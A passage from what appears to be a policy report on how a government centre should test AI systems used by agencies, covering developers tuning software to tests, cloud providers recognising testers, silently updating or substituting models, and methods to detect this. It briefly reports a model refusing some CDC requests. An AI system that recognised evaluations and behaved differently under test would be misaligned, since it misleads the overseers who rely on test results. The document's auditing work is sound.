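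Software that searches very large databases is harder to test because the centre may be unable to copy them. NIST's 2017 plan described searches of up to 25 million people, while Mobile Fortify draws on about 1.2 billion images. The National Academies have called for research on databases with tens or hundreds of millions of entries. Until there is more evidence, testers could measure how error rates grow from 1 to 5 to 25 million entries, then run a smaller trial on the agency's full database. The trial would be a check on projections from the smaller databases, which could be badly wrong at a billion entries.

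### Repeated tests and oversized models

A developer can tune its software to a test without ever seeing the data, because each result shows which changes helped. Suppose it submits 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 1%, and the centre runs 10,000 trials on each. If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 0.8% by chance, and the developer can advertise a fifth fewer errors without having improved the software.

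NIST limits submissions partly to make it harder for developers to tune their software to the test data. Developers can submit one version every four months, so submitting 20 would take more than six years. Slow tuning is still possible, and a centre can detect it when software keeps improving on the old data but not on new data. A centre should regularly replace part of its data and keep one set for a single final test. It can let developers fix crashes quickly, but should withhold error rates until the test is over. It can then describe the kind of mistake, such as poor performance on faces in profile, without releasing the pictures.

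Some systems are too large for the centre's computers. Even fingerprint software can be. When NIST tested software that searches for prints from crime scenes, it had machines with at least 128 gigabytes of memory and planned to give each database up to 96 gigabytes, but participants appeared to be struggling to fit theirs in. Language models can need much more. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Time can also be a problem, because 100,000 summaries at 30 seconds each would take one machine about five weeks.

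The signs are memory failures, long queues, or a developer who offers a smaller version "for testing". When software is too slow for its fingerprint search test, NIST asks the developer to speed it up before NIST completes the evaluation. That is reasonable in a voluntary comparison of competing developers, but a centre has to test what the agency will use, because a faster version may make far more mistakes, as the NEC results show.

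The centre could instead borrow computers at a national laboratory, or test on the agency's own machines before they go into service. Its staff would still need to control those machines during the test, disconnect them from outside networks and check the fingerprints. If there is time for only 10,000 trials instead of 100,000, the centre should still run them on the full model and report the wider margin of error. If the model runs only on the provider's computers, the centre has to test it as a cloud-based service instead.

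## Testing a cloud-based service

When a provider keeps a system on its own computers, testers can only send requests and read the replies. They can't fingerprint the system's files, so they can't be sure which program produced the replies. The provider may be another government agency. For example, CBP could change the matching software behind ICE's Mobile Fortify app, or its alert threshold, and nothing would look different on an officer's phone.

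The provider also receives the test data. If testers send 1,000 recorded calls to a translation service, the provider could train the service's next version to translate those calls well without making it better at others. If the calls are real intercepts, sending them may also be a security breach.

A provider can often recognise the tester too, for example from an account in the centre's name or from 10,000 requests sent in one night from a single network address. It could then route those requests to its best model, or have engineers fix problems that ordinary customers would have to put up with. This can happen even if the model does not distinguish the test requests from ordinary ones.

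The service the centre tests may also differ from the one the agency later uses. The provider can update the service without notice during or after the test, or serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible motives for substituting a model: a smaller or compressed model costs less to run, and a busy provider may move requests to whichever model has spare capacity. An analyst can't tell from a fluent summary that a cheaper model wrote it.

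### A procedure for testing a service

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a company's translation service for intercepted calls. The test could go as follows:

1. The agency's contract lets the centre test the service without notice and limits what the provider may do with the test data.
2. The agency gives the testers accounts that look like its analysts' accounts.
3. The testers choose a dated version of the service and set every option themselves.
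4. They send a set of fixed items, which they will use again, and a set of sequestered items, which they will use once.
5. They repeat the fixed items at different hours and on different days.
6. They log every request and reply.
7. Once analysts start using the service, the testers send a few requests every day to look for changes.

As with installed software, the agency has to secure its testing rights in the contract before it signs. Ho and colleagues would also make the purchase of a face-recognition system conditional on tests with the kind of data the agency uses. Their protocol has vendors document every change, but this is of limited use if the notes arrive after a cloud service has changed. The contract should therefore require the provider to give advance notice, perhaps 30 days, and keep the old version available during that time so that testers can run both versions on the same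 items. An urgent security fix can't wait 30 days, but the provider could report it within a day.

When testers use unmarked accounts, the provider knows from the contract that tests will happen, but not when or from which account. Testers should spread their requests over working hours and keep the daily volume close to an analyst's. They can also send the same test items from an account in the centre's name. If that account gets clearly better answers, the provider may be giving the centre special treatment.

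Retention limits should bar the provider from training on test data or letting its staff read it, and should set a deadline for deletion, such as 24 hours. The centre can't confirm deletion, but it can plant invented details in the test items and check whether later versions of the model reproduce them. If they do, the provider has probably trained on the items, but a negative result proves little. Testers should therefore assume that the provider has seen everything they send, and should send real intercepts only to a service running on government-controlled computers.

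Laboratories can tie a result to a dated version, which the provider promises not to change. When iBeta (2023), an accredited testing laboratory, tested an Amazon feature that checks whether a camera is looking at a live face, its letter identified the cloud component as version 3.4.15.0 and gave the test dates. This is good practice, although it depends on the provider reporting the version number accurately.

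Testers also need to test the same product the agency uses, because a provider may sell several under one brand. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic also had a version for national-security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A test of one version could have given a misleading refusal rate for the other.

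Testers need to run a language model repeatedly because its answers can vary, even when they ask for the most likely answer every time. Cai and colleagues did this with 100 questions and two models, and the services' answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. They suspect that small differences in chips and software were the cause. Testers therefore have to compare many answers statistically instead of looking for identical ones.

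The log should record the time, the account, the settings, the version the service reported and the full reply. Refusals and time-outs count as errors, as crashes do with installed software. The agency should keep a similar log of its analysts' requests. If a wrong translation puts someone under surveillance, investigators may need to know a year later which version produced that translation. This log contains sensitive information about the people in the calls, so the agency should store it as securely as the calls.

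### Gender Shades and the Rekognition disputes

The best-known tests of cloud-based AI were done by outsiders on face analysis and face recognition services. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Two existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so the researchers built a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

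In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535, or about 5%. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. By those figures, roughly 10% of the members of colour had a false match, compared with 4% of the others. The ACLU used the same service that Amazon offered to the public, and the test cost $12.33.

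Amazon objected to the ACLU's use of the default threshold, which returned matches with a confidence score of 80% or more. It said this setting suited general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), although a spokesperson had recommended at least 95% for law enforcement. Amazon then repeated the test with 30 times as many faces at the 99% threshold and reported no misidentifications (Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018)).

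Both results can be right, because the ACLU tested the default settings and Amazon tested the settings it recommends. Police didn't always follow Amazon's recommendation. The sheriff's office, for example, set no threshold. If Amazon searched for the same 535 people, its result of zero false positives rules out only false positive rates above about 1 in 180. Amazon also used a stricter threshold, which can miss more true matches, so its result should be reported with a false negative rate.

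A centre can avoid much of this dispute by testing at the agency's own threshold. Testers should send the threshold with every request, because the provider can change the default. They should then check the agency's logs to see whether officers use the same threshold.

A follow-up to Gender Shades started another argument in early 2019. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that Rekognition misclassified darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft's service (ITPro's *MIT research finds ethnic and gender bias in Amazon Rekognition*). Microsoft's error rate for this group had been about 21% in the original study, so by 2019 the old figure greatly overstated its errors.

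Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying the person. That is correct, and the follow-up audit does not show how often Rekognition wrongly identifies people. AWS also said the researchers had used an outdated version, because it had made significant improvements in November. Its own test of the latest version on more than 12,000 images found no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups. But a test of the new version can't show how the old one performed for the customers who used it. A centre could settle such a dispute only if the provider kept the old version available.

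Rekognition was not among the products in the first three parts of NIST's face-recognition tests, according to Privacy SOS, an advocacy site. In its 2019 reply, AWS gave technical reasons, saying that Rekognition runs on many types of Amazon's cloud computers and combines several models with the company's own systems for processing, storing and searching data. AWS said nobody could download it for testing elsewhere, and that testing its parts separately would not reproduce what customers use. It offered to work with NIST to test the whole service.

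AWS had a point, because testing a matching model alone can miss faults in the search system around it. But Microsoft also sold face recognition through its cloud and still submitted algorithms to NIST. A centre could ask a provider for both the isolated model and access to the live service. It could use the model to measure rare false positives on photographs the company never sees, and the live service to check that the complete system performs similarly.

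### Services that change without notice

Language models have since become the clearest examples of services that change over time. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Those versions were labelled by date, so customers could at least know that they differed.

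Customers may not be warned when a cloud-based service changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reports from developers in March 2023 that GPT-4 had started following instructions differently and writing code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Ordinary monitoring did not catch the change because it checks for technical failures, and the service was still answering every request. The paper estimates that teams take between a day and several weeks to detect such changes. Developers' impressions are weak evidence, though, since people may notice more faults once they start looking for them.

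*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting changes to the model behind a service. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The researchers send the single letter "x" many times, average these logarithms, and repeat the process later. They then pool the two sets of replies and randomly split them into two new groups thousands of times, to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference between the averages. In laboratory trials, the method detected some changes as small as a single step of further training.

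The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes. Fireworks had the highest rate, at about 2.2 per service per year. Checking one service hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

The method does not show what changed. A new chip or a software upgrade could trigger an alarm, just as a new model could, and the change may not affect the agency's work. The method also needs a service that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace returned them. A centre could require log probabilities in the contract, run the cheap check every hour, and send its fixed items again after any alarm.

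### Comparing two runs on the same items

Suppose testers have 1,000 fixed items, each a short recorded call with a question that a correct translation would answer. In January the service answers 950 correctly, and in March it answers 930. The obvious calculation treats the two runs as separate samples and divides the difference in accuracy by its standard error:

z = (0.95 − 0.93) ÷ √(0.94 × 0.06 × 2/1,000) ≈ 1.9

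The usual 5% significance level requires 1.96, so the testers would conclude that the fall could be due to chance.

That calculation ignores the fact that both runs used the same calls. Suppose 30 answers that were right in January are wrong in March, and 10 that were wrong are now right. The other 960 items had the same result both times and say nothing about whether the service got worse. If it hadn't, each of the 40 changed items would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and testers would expect about 20 of each. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, measures the departure from an even split:

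McNemar statistic = (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

A statistic of 10 or more would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 comparisons (p ≈ 0.002). The paired test gives strong evidence of a decline, which the other calculation would not have shown.

The result depends on how many items changed as well as on the totals. If 120 answers had become wrong and 100 had become right, accuracy would still have fallen from 950 to 930, but the statistic would be only about 1.8 (20² ÷ 220). A difference that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Testers must therefore keep the result for every item. They should also run the items several times on the first day to learn how many answers change while the service presumably stays the same.

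A centre that makes this comparison every month at the 5% significance level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the service never changes. A stricter level of 0.4% for each comparison would reduce that chance to about 5%, and the fall in the example would still be significant.

Testers also need to see which items changed. Suppose 25 of the 30 new errors were in calls in one dialect, which made up 100 of the 1,000 items. Overall accuracy fell by two percentage points, but a quarter of the calls in that dialect went from a correct translation to a wrong one. An agency that intercepts mainly that dialect should probably stop using the new version, whatever the overall figure.

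The provider could have trained on the fixed test items after the first run, so a higher score on them is weak evidence of improvement unless the service also does better on new items. A lower score is still useful evidence of decline, because training on the items would be unlikely to reduce the score.

### Detecting a substituted model

Asking a model to identify itself does not reliably show whether a service is running the model it advertises. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the answers usually named the model's family, but seldom gave its exact size or said whether the provider had compressed it. An instruction hidden from the user could also make a model give another model's name.

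Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely. The researchers trained programs to tell an original model's text from a compressed copy's, but the programs did no better than guessing. General exams didn't help much either. One large Llama model from Meta averaged 78.2% on a standard exam, and its compressed copy averaged 77.8%. A provider could also recognise exam questions and send only those to the full model.

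An agency may not mind if a compressed model replaces the original, provided it makes no more mistakes. But a small difference in scores on a general exam does not show that the replacement is harmless, because the extra mistakes may fall mainly on one dialect or one kind of name. The centre's own error measurements are more useful here than determining which model is running.

A provider can also mix models, for example by sending one request in ten to a cheaper one. Testers who compare average behaviour may see almost no difference, because nine answers in ten still come from the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes an audit harder for the provider to recognise by using ordinary questions and asking each one only once. Even an audit that the provider can't recognise may be too weak to detect a small share of substitutes.

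*API-TAIL* (2026) offers a stronger method. Testers run their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how unlikely it would be to give each of the service's answers. An honest provider may use settings that raise or lower the likelihood of all the answers, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and flags the service if there are too many.

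The researchers tested the method on 26 services that they had reason to consider honest, and on mixtures in which a substitute wrote some of the answers. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitute in 13 of 16 settings. Their adapted version of the rank-based test detected none of the 10% mixtures on which they compared the two methods. An audit with the new method cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

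It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and giving longer answers. At 10% substitution it detected nothing even with 400 requests. An agency would particularly want to catch this kind of substitution, because a provider that returns to an older release may bring back faults that the centre has already reported.

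The highest false-alarm rate for an honest service was 6.9%, so testers should repeat an audit on new questions before accusing anyone.

The largest obstacle is that testers need the advertised model's weights. They can download the weights of an open model, but the developers of most leading commercial models keep theirs secret. The centre can still compare such a service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may show that the model has changed but not whether the service was running the advertised model at the start.

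### Frozen copies, enclaves and proofs

An agency can avoid many of these problems by having the provider place a copy of the model in a government cloud, meaning computers that a contractor runs for government users under government security rules. If only the agency can replace the copy, the provider can't update the model without the agency knowing or see the test data. Testers can fingerprint the files and treat the system much like installed software. However, the agency has to pay for computers that other customers don't share, and the model becomes outdated. If a new slang word for a weapon spreads among the people the agency listens to, a translation model may keep mistranslating it until the agency installs a newer version.

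The provider may refuse to hand over its weights, even to a government cloud. A possible compromise is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware that hides its contents from the computer's owner. The provider loads an encrypted model, the centre sends encrypted test items, and neither can read the other's material. The hardware can also sign a report, called an attestation, containing a fingerprint of the loaded software and model. If the agency checks that fingerprint each time analysts use the service, it can confirm that they are using the version the centre tested.

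Enclaves have become fast enough to be practical, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with eight billion weights on one Nvidia chip, with and without an enclave. The enclave reduced the text produced per second by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with one request at a time. A much larger model spread over many chips might slow down more.

The centre would still have to trust the hardware. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server, as the provider has, can extract the keys that sign these reports. An enclave therefore protects well against a careless provider or a curious engineer, but less well against a company determined to cheat. Guards or government inspectors at the data centre would reduce this risk. An attestation also covers only what is inside the enclave, so the provider must be prevented from changing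 any outside instructions or search tools that affect the answers.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs still require far too much extra computing to be used routinely with large language models.

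A cheaper measure is for the provider to sign each reply together with a statement of which model version produced it. A false statement would be evidence in a lawsuit, though the signature would not prove that the statement is true. The provider could also deposit the tested weights in a sealed government facility. Testers would then have the reference copy that the method in *API-TAIL* needs, and could audit a few hundred ordinary replies every month.

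A frozen copy is the best choice for intercepted messages and other secret data because it keeps the data away from the provider. An enclave is a reasonable second choice when the provider won't release its weights. For unclassified work where a mistake would do little harm, a dated version, signed replies and frequent checks should usually be enough.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disputed how much influence a supplier keeps over a model after delivery. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms permitting all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. An internal memorandum gave several reasons,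 including Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Whether Anthropic could do this to a model already in use depends on how the department received it. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department used special models called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back-door access once its technology was deployed in a national-security system. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model, and it restricted that use only by contract. A monitoring program scored requests for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the program couldn't block anything.

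The arrangement was therefore closer to a copy of the model running in someone else's cloud than to an ordinary online service. A tester would still have needed to ask who at the partner company could replace the model.

The district court ruled mainly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a broader procurement law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

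Anthropic had told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority read the law as applying even if Anthropic's motives were good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

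The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic could not access the deployed model, but it would train the next one. Freezing a copy therefore keeps a test result applicable only until the agency wants a newer version, which the centre would also have to test.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the exclusion. All suppliers' language models are unpredictable, and a centre can measure some of the effects. It could give the old and new versions the same 1,000 lawful tasks and use the paired test to check whether refusals or serious mistakes had become more common. It could run the same comparison on a rival company's model.

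A centre could also test Anthropic's warning that using Claude for mass surveillance might collect more information about US persons than the user intended. Testers could adapt the test for masked names by asking the model about a foreign target and counting how many of the invented Americans it included unnecessarily.

Such tests would have given the judges measurements of how the deployed model behaved. They would not have resolved the dispute over which uses the contract should permit, and they could not prove that a supplier would never sabotage a later version.

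### Installed and cloud testing compared

These are the main differences for a centre that has to plan both kinds of test:

| | Installed software | Cloud-based service |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On computers that the centre or agency controls | On the provider's computers |
| Identifying the version | Testers compare file fingerprints | Testers rely on the provider's word, unless they have an attestation or a reference copy |
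| Secrecy of test data | The data can stay at the centre | The provider receives the data, unless an enclave hides them |
| Special treatment of testers | The developer may submit a better version than it sells | The provider may give better answers to accounts it recognises |
| Repeating a test | The same copy should give nearly the same scores | Answers may vary, so testers need repeated runs and paired comparisons |
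| Changes after the test | Somebody has to install a new version or change a setting | The provider can change the service at any time |
| Access to weights and code | Possible if the contract allows it | Usually none |
| Very large models | May not fit on the centre's computers | The provider supplies the computers |
| Investigating an old error | Testers can run the archived copy again | Testers need good logs, and a provider that still offers the old version |
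| Work after deployment | Occasional checks of files and settings | Frequent checks for silent updates and substitutes |

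## Reporting results, acting on failures and retesting

Suppose a centre finds that an airport camera misses people on the watchlist who wear a certain kind of glasses, and that it wrongly flags some groups of travellers far more often than others. The agency needs the full details of both problems. The public has a good claim to know about the wrongful flags, but publishing the problem with glasses would show people on the watchlist how to evade the camera. The centre therefore needs to write more than one report, and Congress needs to decide what an agency must do after a bad test result.

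### Three versions of the report

The centre should give the agency a full classified report with every error count, setting and successful attack. It should withhold the sequestered data, because the agency could pass them to the developer. The centre can describe the faults to the developer separately.

The centre should send a shorter classified version directly to the agency's inspector general and congressional oversight committees on the day the agency gets the full report, because an agency that controls delivery can delay it. The shorter version should be clear to non-engineers and state what the centre could not test and whether the agency withheld anything.

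The third version is a public summary. These are reasonable defaults for what each version contains:

| | Agency | Congress and inspector general | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, version and purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the system's existence is secret |
| False positive rates by group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False negative rates by group | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they would help people evade the system |
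| Alert threshold and camera positions | Exact | On request | No |
| Successful attacks | Step by step | Type and success rate | Only that the centre tested for attacks |
| What the agency did about the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |

Publishing a false negative rate helps an adversary more than publishing a false positive rate. A false positive rate mostly helps innocent travellers estimate how likely they are to be wrongly flagged. But if the public knows that a camera misses older women twice as often as anyone else, a smuggling gang could recruit older women. For a watchlist camera, the centre could publish the overall false negative rate and keep the rates for each group in the classified versions.

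Agencies decide what is classified, so an agency could block an embarrassing summary by calling it secret. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide an error or avoid embarrassment, but an outsider can rarely prove that they have done so. A statute could give the agency 30 days to object to particular lines. The centre would then publish the rest, state how many lines it had removed, and send the removed lines to the inspector general. If even the system's existence is secret, the centre can still publish each year how many secret systems it tested, how many failed, and how many of those the agency used anyway.

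### A model summary

The system in this example is invented, and so are the results:

| GateMatch 4.2 | Summary of test, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use | Cameras compare arriving air travellers with a watchlist and alert an officer |
| Trials | 1,000 volunteers at a replica checkpoint; stored photographs of 240,000 other people in eight equal groups |
| Missed matches | 40 of 1,000 listed volunteers, or 4% (95% range: 2.9% to 5.4%) |
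| False alerts | 240 of 240,000, or 0.1% |
| Worst-affected group | Women born in West Africa: 90 of 30,000, or 0.3% |
| Limit set before the test | 0.2% for every group |
| Result | Failed for one group |
| In practice | If 10 of a million travellers are on the list, fewer than 1 alert in 100 will be correct |
| Condition of use | Officers must check documents and fingerprints before detaining anyone |
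| Not tested | Children, phone cameras, use outside airports, and whether the use is lawful |
| Withheld | Alert threshold, camera positions, trials with disguises |
| Expires | September 2028, or earlier if the software, use or travellers change |

A journalist can see from this that the software failed and for whom, and a defence lawyer can see that a match alone is weak evidence. Someone on the watchlist can learn that the cameras miss about one listed person in 25, but not how to avoid being recognised.

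### CAISI's reports and the secret testing framework

A government tester may not be free to publish its results. On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI, which tests companies' models rather than agencies' systems, to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

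The administration does not appear to have published the instruction. The best official record of it is a 26 June letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In it, Budd cites the Journal's report and asks Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

The pause was probably only partial. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. It also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. Perhaps officials still allow reports on Chinese models.

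The administration has also withheld the framework for its voluntary tests of new models. It finished the framework on 1 August, and only participating companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, were to see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to order four agencies to process the request quickly.

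The government released 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that Cairncross's office later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents.

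The security argument for withholding results is that a report on what a model can do may help someone misuse it. According to the Journal, officials gave the instruction as they grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The June order also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd accepts that foreign states may try to steal or sabotage American technology, but he objects to withholding results because published tests help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe products. He cites CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models as an example.

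Protect Democracy makes the accountability argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. It adds that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before, so people should not have to trust that it is acting in good faith.

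Secrecy is easier to defend for results than for rules. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company's network is dangerous in itself, unlike a statement of which companies take part and under what legal authority. The government could argue that a developer could build a model to stay just below a published threshold, which might justify keeping a few numbers secret.

The case for openness is stronger for agencies' own systems, because an agency that hides a bad result is hiding its own mistakes from the people they affect. A centre should publish its procedures and error limits in full. Publishing a false positive limit does no harm if a developer then builds a face matcher to stay just below it, since that is the limit's purpose. The statute that creates the centre should include the duty to publish a summary, because officials can order an end to voluntary publication.

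### What a failed test should trigger

The NSCAI's draft did not require agencies to act on a bad result. A statute could provide for four responses, depending on how serious the failure is:

1. Advice. The system meets its limits but has a minor fault, such as a confusing warning on the officer's screen. The agency replies in writing within 60 days and may decline to change anything.
2. A required fix. The system exceeds a limit, but officers can catch the errors in the meantime. The agency has a deadline, perhaps 120 days, and the centre then tests the repair.
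3. Limits on use. The system works in some conditions and fails in others. An agency might keep using a translation tool for standard Arabic, for example, but send calls in one dialect to a human linguist.
4. A bar on deployment. The errors could lead to detention, surveillance or another serious harm, and no practical limit or check would prevent it. The agency may not start using the system, or must stop.

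GateMatch, an invented system, would have to be fixed and its use limited, because a fingerprint check can separate most innocent travellers from people on the list. If officers on the street used the same software and treated a match as proof, the same error rate could justify barring it.

A bar also has drawbacks. If an agency switches off a face-recognition camera, its officers go back to comparing faces from memory, and they may make more mistakes than the software. The centre should therefore test the old method too where it can, and an agency should be able to cite that comparison when it asks for a limit instead of a bar.

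The centre should report its findings, with the consequences of failure set by statute. If a university or company runs the centre, its staff probably can't lawfully give orders to a federal agency. The statute could instead forbid the agency to use a high-stakes system that exceeds its error limits, much as OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards. Under the memorandum, however, the agency judges its own compliance.

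Somebody must be able to override a bar on using a tool that has failed its test, for instance when no other tool can read a rare script and there is a bomb threat that week. This power should belong to the head of the department, such as the secretary of homeland security or the attorney general, who should not be able to delegate it. The chief AI officer is too involved in the programme to hold it. Unlike a waiver from testing, an override comes after a failure, so the person who signs it knows the fault.

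A written record of the override should state the test result, the reason for using the system anyway, the alternatives the agency considered, the protection for people the system misjudges, and an end date no more than 90 days away. The department should send the record to the centre, the inspector general and the committees within seven days. It should also tag every decision that relied on the system during the override, so that investigators can later find the people affected. A secretary may sign whatever the staff put forward, but a named person will at least have to explain the decision if it goes wrong.

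When a system already in use fails a test, the agency also has to review the alerts it has already raised, because fixing the software doesn't correct existing files. If GateMatch had raised 3,000 alerts about West African women before the test, officers should recheck those files, remove false suspicions, and tell any other agency that received them.

### Whether the oversight bodies can act

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) seems well suited to read a centre's classified reports. Congress created it to check that counterterrorism work respects privacy and civil liberties, and its members can see secret material. It has played a major role in exposing misuse of Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).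 But the board can only investigate and advise, and only one of its five seats is filled.

President Trump removed the board's three Democrats in 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum. Travis LeBlanc, one of the members removed, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board cannot conduct business at the board level without a quorum.

The staff still publish reports, under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In an April 2026 report, they largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched too rarely for Americans' information. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called the report the work of a single member hostile to civil liberties and said nobody should take it seriously. That may be too harsh on the staff. A later report, described in PCLOB's *Events and Press*,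 found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and does little to direct its resources. The staff could probably read a centre's reports competently, but the board could not adopt a finding of its own.

The courts are unlikely to restore the board soon. LeBlanc and another former member, Edward Felten, won in district court in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) suspended that ruling in July. The appeals court then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

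On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Slaughter* that the president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The former PCLOB members can argue that a board that only investigates and advises differs from a regulator. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still treated their case as open in mid-November. Anyone designing a new federal board to act on test results should assume that the president will be able to dismiss its members.

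At DHS, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints and recommends changes. In March 2025 the department moved to eliminate almost all of the office's roughly 150 jobs. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said that the office still existed and would carry out its legal duties. An office can remain open with too few people to investigate anything, so before relying on it, a centre should ask how many investigators it has and how many complaints they closed in the past year.

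Inspectors general are in a better position because they can obtain their department's records and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The DHS inspector general kept the job when President Trump dismissed others in January 2025, and published the critical audit of the department's AI soon afterwards. But inspectors general cannot order an agency to switch off a system, and one who saw others dismissed may be more cautious. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone.

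Only the courts can both compel an agency to stop and award money to somebody it has harmed. But to sue, a person must show a concrete injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls, because they could not show that it was doing so or soon would. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses to claim damages for the false label. A US person with a false match in an agency's files may face the same obstacle until the agency shares or acts on the match.

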